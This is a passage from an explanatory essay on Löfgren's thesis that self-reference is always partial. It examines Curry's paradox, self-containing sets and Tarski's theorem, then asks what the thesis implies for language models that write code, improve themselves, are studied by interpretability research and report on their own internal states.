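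To achieve this, Patrakeev has to accept formulas that have no value, and he uses a logic that allows for them. He also has to restrict reasoning with "if", because of Curry's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the paradox with a sentence like "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then, by ordinary reasoning with "if", Santa Claus exists. So if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Reflectica blocks this argument by allowing one of the steps only for formulas that have a value.

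Patrakeev writes that the restricted rule "looks safe", but he does not prove that reflectica is consistent, meaning that no expression has two values. He also leaves the full theory to later papers and does not give the rules for reflectica's symbol for "has a value". If those rules correctly identified every formula without a value, the second version of the liar could arise again. Reflectica is therefore a plausible design for a language that states its own rules, but it has not yet been shown to be a counterexample to Löfgren's thesis.

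### A set that contains only itself

Löfgren's 1968 paper shows that complete self-reproduction is consistent. This seems to contradict his later work *On the partiality of self-reference*, which argues that every consistent form of self-reference is partial.

In the earlier paper, Löfgren treated an explanation as a process that produces the thing explained, as a proof produces a theorem. One can then ask what explains the process, and so on. This chain would be complete if it came back to where it started. In the shortest loop, a thing explains itself. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that no function can be its own argument, and the biologist Robert Rosen thought that a self-reproducing machine, taken literally, involved a paradox.

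Löfgren translated the question into set theory, where a function is a set of ordered pairs. He proved that something completely reproduces itself, in a sense he defined exactly, if and only if it is a set x with

x = {x}

This set's only member is itself. Many versions of set theory include an axiom that rules it out, but without this axiom ordinary set theory does not settle whether it exists. Using a result of Dana Scott's, Löfgren concluded that one can add such a set to Quine's theory without introducing a contradiction. Wittgenstein and Rosen were wrong to think that something was impossible when ordinary reasoning leaves it open.

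The two papers are compatible because x = {x} is an object that contains itself, not a description. A set theorist describes it in a separate sentence, which readers still have to interpret. The object also explains nothing, because in the matching proof the theorem is its own axiom, so the proof assumes what it is supposed to show.

But the 1968 result limits the later claim. If a set that contains itself counts as self-reference, then some self-reference is complete and consistent. To keep the claim that self-reference is always partial, Löfgren has to restrict it to descriptions that need interpreting, which he did in 1990 by treating all self-reference as linguistic. The set then no longer counts as self-reference, and it becomes misleading to call it a complete self-explanation, as he had in 1968.

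### What a complete description would be

Much of the dispute comes from using "complete description" for different things. There are at least three:

- **A rulebook** states the rules that lead from the strings of a language to what they stand for.
- **A truth definition** is a formula of the language that applies to all its true sentences and no others.
- **A self-reading text** needs no reader or machine to interpret it.

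A language can often be used to state its own rules, as Python can. But by Tarski's theorem, no consistent theory that meets his conditions can define truth for its own language. No text in any language can read itself either, but that is trivial, because a text does nothing until something reads it.

The distinction between a procedure's rules and their execution matters for a claim Löfgren made in 1992. Gödel had defined a formal system by a mechanical procedure for producing formulas, and Löfgren wrote that no theory in the system can completely describe such procedures. If he meant the rules, this is wrong, since Gödel's proof works because arithmetic can describe the procedure step by step. If he meant that describing the procedure does not carry it out, he was right, but the same is true of any procedure.

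Löfgren's broadest claims require "complete description" to mean a text that reads itself. Of the three senses, only this one rules out a complete description in every language, from DNA to Python to English. His argument from finite descriptions can show only that a complete description in this sense is impossible. His claim that self-reference is always partial also depends on this sense, because the last step on his ladder of self-description is running the machine. Non-detachability is a similar point about the person describing, who needs a language they already understand.

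The tension between describability and interpretability, which concerns rulebooks and truth definitions, is more substantial. In several cases, a language can describe more of itself because some of its programs have no result or some of its sentences have no truth value, but this pattern is not a theorem about all languages.

Löfgren's claim that people can sometimes overcome the complementarity in a metalanguage holds only if the complementarity is understood in the sense that concerns defining truth. A metalanguage can define truth for a simpler language, but it cannot supply a self-reading text, because its own sentences need a reader too. So none of the three senses makes the complementarity both universal and possible to overcome. Löfgren could have kept his claim by restricting his thesis to languages that meet Tarski's conditions, but the thesis would then add little to Tarski's theorem.

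## What the thesis says about AI systems that model themselves

Löfgren wrote in 1988 that "artificial intelligence", as computer science courses then taught it, had little if anything to do with intelligence. He objected to reducing a subject to what the available mathematics could handle. Information theory left out what messages mean, and he thought AI courses had narrowed their subject in a similar way. He noted that Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines ended with learning as the key phenomenon, but that Turing had not worked out a logic of learning. Löfgren was criticizing how AI was taught and made no prediction about what machines can't do. His criticism also applies less well today, because AI systems now get most of their abilities from learning.

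### Programs for partly known tasks

It is easier to test Löfgren's claim that no programming language can completely handle the work of programming. He called this work inductive because a programmer who only partly knows a task has to infer the rest. He thought that without a metalanguage, the programmer must use "human capacities beyond description in the programming language".

He was right that no method can always find the program a customer has in mind from a finite list of examples, because infinitely many programs fit any such list. If the examples are 1, 2, 4, the next number could be 8 (by doubling) or 7 (by adding 1, then 2, then 3). But human programmers face the same limit and still write useful software.

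Language models are a harder test of the claim. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using a large set of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025) point out in *From intelligence to autopoiesis* that such models now generate code. The models often start from a few sentences of English that leave much unsaid, fill the gaps with guesses, run the code and repair it. This work is inductive, yet a program does it, and engineers can write down that program in full, including its weights.

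Löfgren could reply that English is the metalanguage here, since the request is in English and people wrote much of the training text. That is fair, but the model handles English by computation, so the work doesn't always require abilities that no program has. Still, no program can do the work correctly for every task, but we can't infer from this how often a given program will succeed.

### Arguments that resemble Löfgren's

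Two recent works on AI draw on traditions close to Löfgren's, but neither cites him. Paul (2025), in *Irreducible parallelism*, argues that AI systems are not complex in the way living things are. In a cell, DNA supplies the information for making proteins, and proteins repair DNA, so each acts on the other. Paul qualifies this example but still includes such exchanges of role in his definition of a complex system, and he holds that a machine working through instructions one after another cannot capture them. He quotes the same warning from Emil Post that Löfgren quoted, but takes his argument mainly from the philosopher Gotthard Günther and from Rudolf Kaehr, who developed Günther's logic.

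Löfgren's point that programs can apply to themselves gives a reason to doubt Paul's conclusion. A program that edits its own source code acts on that text, and the changed text then determines how the program acts. The program and its text can therefore exchange roles on an ordinary serial computer.

Zönnchen and colleagues base their argument on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory. In it, a system draws a line between itself and its environment, and some systems can also examine and redraw that line, which Luhmann called re-entry. Zönnchen and colleagues doubt that language models have this ability or ever will, though they do not rule it out. A model would need to treat its own computations as something that could have gone differently. They see re-entry as something people have and language models probably lack, whereas Löfgren's limit applies to both.

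Other authors argue directly from the theorems about self-reference. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims that no finite system can produce, by itself, a certain statement about its own limits, and that this holds for every AI system. The proof of the general claim is short:

1. Suppose a finite system derives a statement that describes its own limits.
2. To do this, it must contain a representation of itself.
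3. That representation would contain another, and so on without end.
4. A finite system has no room for an endless series, so the supposition is false.

The error is in step 3. A system can contain a representation of itself without containing a full-size copy, as the self-printing Python program does with its template.

Logic also provides a counterexample to the conclusion. An ordinary theory of arithmetic, T, can prove the sentence "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G", where G is Gödel's undecidable sentence. This sentence describes a limit of T itself, and Gödel's second theorem depends on T being able to prove it. T can therefore derive a good deal about its own limits, although it cannot prove its own consistency.

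Buono also has a more careful theorem, which covers only systems that can express statements about what they can derive. He concedes that practical language models probably don't meet this condition, but he applies the theorem to a language model combined with a proof checker. If the combination meets his conditions, Gödel's theorem already implies that it leaves some sentences undecided. This doesn't mean that the combination cannot describe its own limits.

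### Whether an AI system can fully know itself

A program can contain all of its own code, so Löfgren's thesis does not rule out full self-knowledge in an AI system if that means having all the rules the system follows.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes such a program in detail. It consists of a body, which does the computing, and a coded description of the body. The program recovers its whole text by decoding the description and putting the result next to the description itself. It can then simulate itself for at most T steps, a limit fixed in advance, so the simulation always stops but covers only the first T steps.

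Zhang and colleagues do not think current language models work like this. A model's weights are far larger than the amount of text it can take in at once, and nobody has established that deployed models can read or control their own weights. These are facts about how engineers build and run the models, but nothing in logic prevents an AI system from opening a file of its own weights and examining it piece by piece.

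Full knowledge might instead mean predicting everything one will do. A robot that announces whether it will turn left or right and then does the opposite can never announce its turn correctly, but a bystander who hears the announcement can predict the turn. This fits Löfgren's pattern, in which an outsider overcomes a limit that holds on the inside. However, the limit comes from the robot's rule, not from a gap in its language, so the robot would be wrong every time even if it stored a perfect description of the rule.

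### Probabilities in place of truth

A system that fully knew itself might also be able to define truth for its own language, which Tarski's theorem rules out under its conditions. In 2013, Paul Christiano and co-authors came close to such a definition by using probabilities. Zhang and colleagues mention the 2013 result as a partial way around the related problem that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness.

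Let P(A) be the probability that a theory gives to the sentence A. The theory's language also has a symbol for P, so its sentences can be about the theory's own probabilities. Christiano and co-authors required that, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1

Suppose the theory gives "it will rain" a probability of 0.7. It must then assign probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for any narrower range around 0.7. It need not assign probability 1 to the claim that the probability is exactly 0.7.

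This small allowance is enough to avoid the liar paradox. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence R for which the theory proves

R ↔ P(⌜R⌝) < 1/2

- If P(R) were less than 1/2, the theory would be certain of this, and therefore certain of R. Then P(R) would be 1.
- If P(R) were more than 1/2, the theory would be certain of that, and therefore certain that R is false. Then P(R) would be 0.

P(R) must be exactly 1/2, because any higher or lower value leads to a contradiction. The theory then assigns probability 1 to P(R) being within any positive distance of 1/2, however small, but leaves open whether P(R) is slightly less than 1/2. If it had to assign probability 1 to the exact value, it would also assign probability 1 to R being false, and the contradiction would return.

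Christiano and co-authors proved that some assignment of probabilities obeys the usual laws and meets this requirement for all sentences at once. The result is not a design for an AI system, because no program can compute such an assignment for a theory that includes arithmetic. A program that did would separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones, which no program can do. But the result does show that a self-description need not be poor just because it must be incomplete, since a theory's error or uncertainty about its own probabilities can be smaller than any margin one chooses.

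### Whether an AI system can improve itself

An AI system may be able to improve itself even if it cannot fully know itself. For example, a Python program could change a setting in its own source code that affects its speed, time itself on some test problems, and keep the change if it runs faster. It needs to be able to find the setting and use a clock, but it doesn't need a complete account of Python.

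Löfgren's own examples also count against the inference. In his account of genetics, natural selection improves organisms although no organism has a complete description of itself. Von Neumann, whose work Löfgren used, thought that machines above a certain size could build machines more complex than themselves, while smaller ones could build only simpler machines. A self-reproducing machine could carry an extra part that played no role in reproduction, and its offspring would inherit a chance change to the description of that part.

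The program that Zhang and colleagues describe can change itself much more thoroughly. It simulates its own code, scores the result and writes a modified version, which runs next. It can even replace the part that makes the modifications:

1. It stores the new code as data, without running it.
2. It changes the setting that determines where the next version starts, so that the new code takes control.
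3. The new code overwrites the old.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can reach any other program through a finite series of such changes. The changes are not necessarily improvements, and by a theorem of Henry Rice, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program makes it better. They avoid this problem by judging each version only on what it does within T steps, so a change that does harm only later can pass the test.

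Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that a system needs this kind of introspection to keep modifying itself without outside help. They prove only that a self-contained program needs a description of its whole body to be able to change every part of itself deliberately. Useful improvements can involve changing much less. They cite the Gödel Agent, which rewrites the code that organises a language model's work but not the model itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system that rewrites its own code, relies on outside benchmarks to identify better versions. Both modify themselves without a complete self-description. Whether such systems will go on improving depends on their tests, their computing power and the changes they try, which Löfgren's thesis does not cover.

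### Whether people can understand an AI system

An AI system's inability to fully describe itself does not imply that people cannot understand it. Löfgren thought that an outside metalanguage could sometimes give a better description. Engineers study a model from outside, using mathematics, measurements and experiments that need not be available to the model.

Zhang and colleagues cite, for example, a 2025 experiment in which Ferrando and co-authors found patterns inside language models that distinguish people and things the model has information about from those it does not. Altering these patterns made the models more or less likely to produce made-up information. The experiment explains only a small part of how a model works, but it did not rely on the model's reports about itself.

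Studying a system from the outside still leaves some difficulties. Large models are hard to understand because they have so many weights and because training, rather than a programmer, sets them. Rice's theorem applies to outsiders too, so there is no general method for checking what every program will do. But people can prove things about particular programs and test others.

Löfgren's thesis matters more for what a model's sentences mean than for how the model computes them. Löfgren doubted that English has a metalanguage. If he was right, nobody can completely explain how English sentences, including those a model writes, get their meaning. People could still explain how the model computes its sentences, because the computation is arithmetic on weights, which mathematicians can describe without first settling how English works.

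### What language models can report about themselves

Researchers have begun to test whether language models have any special access to their own internal states. Song and co-authors tested 21 models in 2025, in an experiment that Zhang and colleagues summarise. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can check whether it assigns a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here". They can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. If its answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities more closely than they match a similar model's.

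Song and co-authors did not find this advantage. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its general similarity to other models would predict, so they concluded that the models were not drawing on privileged access to themselves. A separate 2025 study tested temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models could estimate their own temperature, but they estimated another model's just as well.

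By contrast, Binder and co-authors reported in 2025 that a model predicted its own behaviour in new cases better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model could have access to some facts about itself and not to others, and training could make a difference.

None of these results is evidence for or against Löfgren's thesis, because it does not predict that a model will misreport its own judgements of grammar, or that another model will report them equally well. If a future model reported all these judgements correctly, its reports would still be sentences that someone has to interpret, so the thesis would be unaffected. These errors depend on how engineers built and trained particular models, and only further experiments can show how much the errors would fall with better training.
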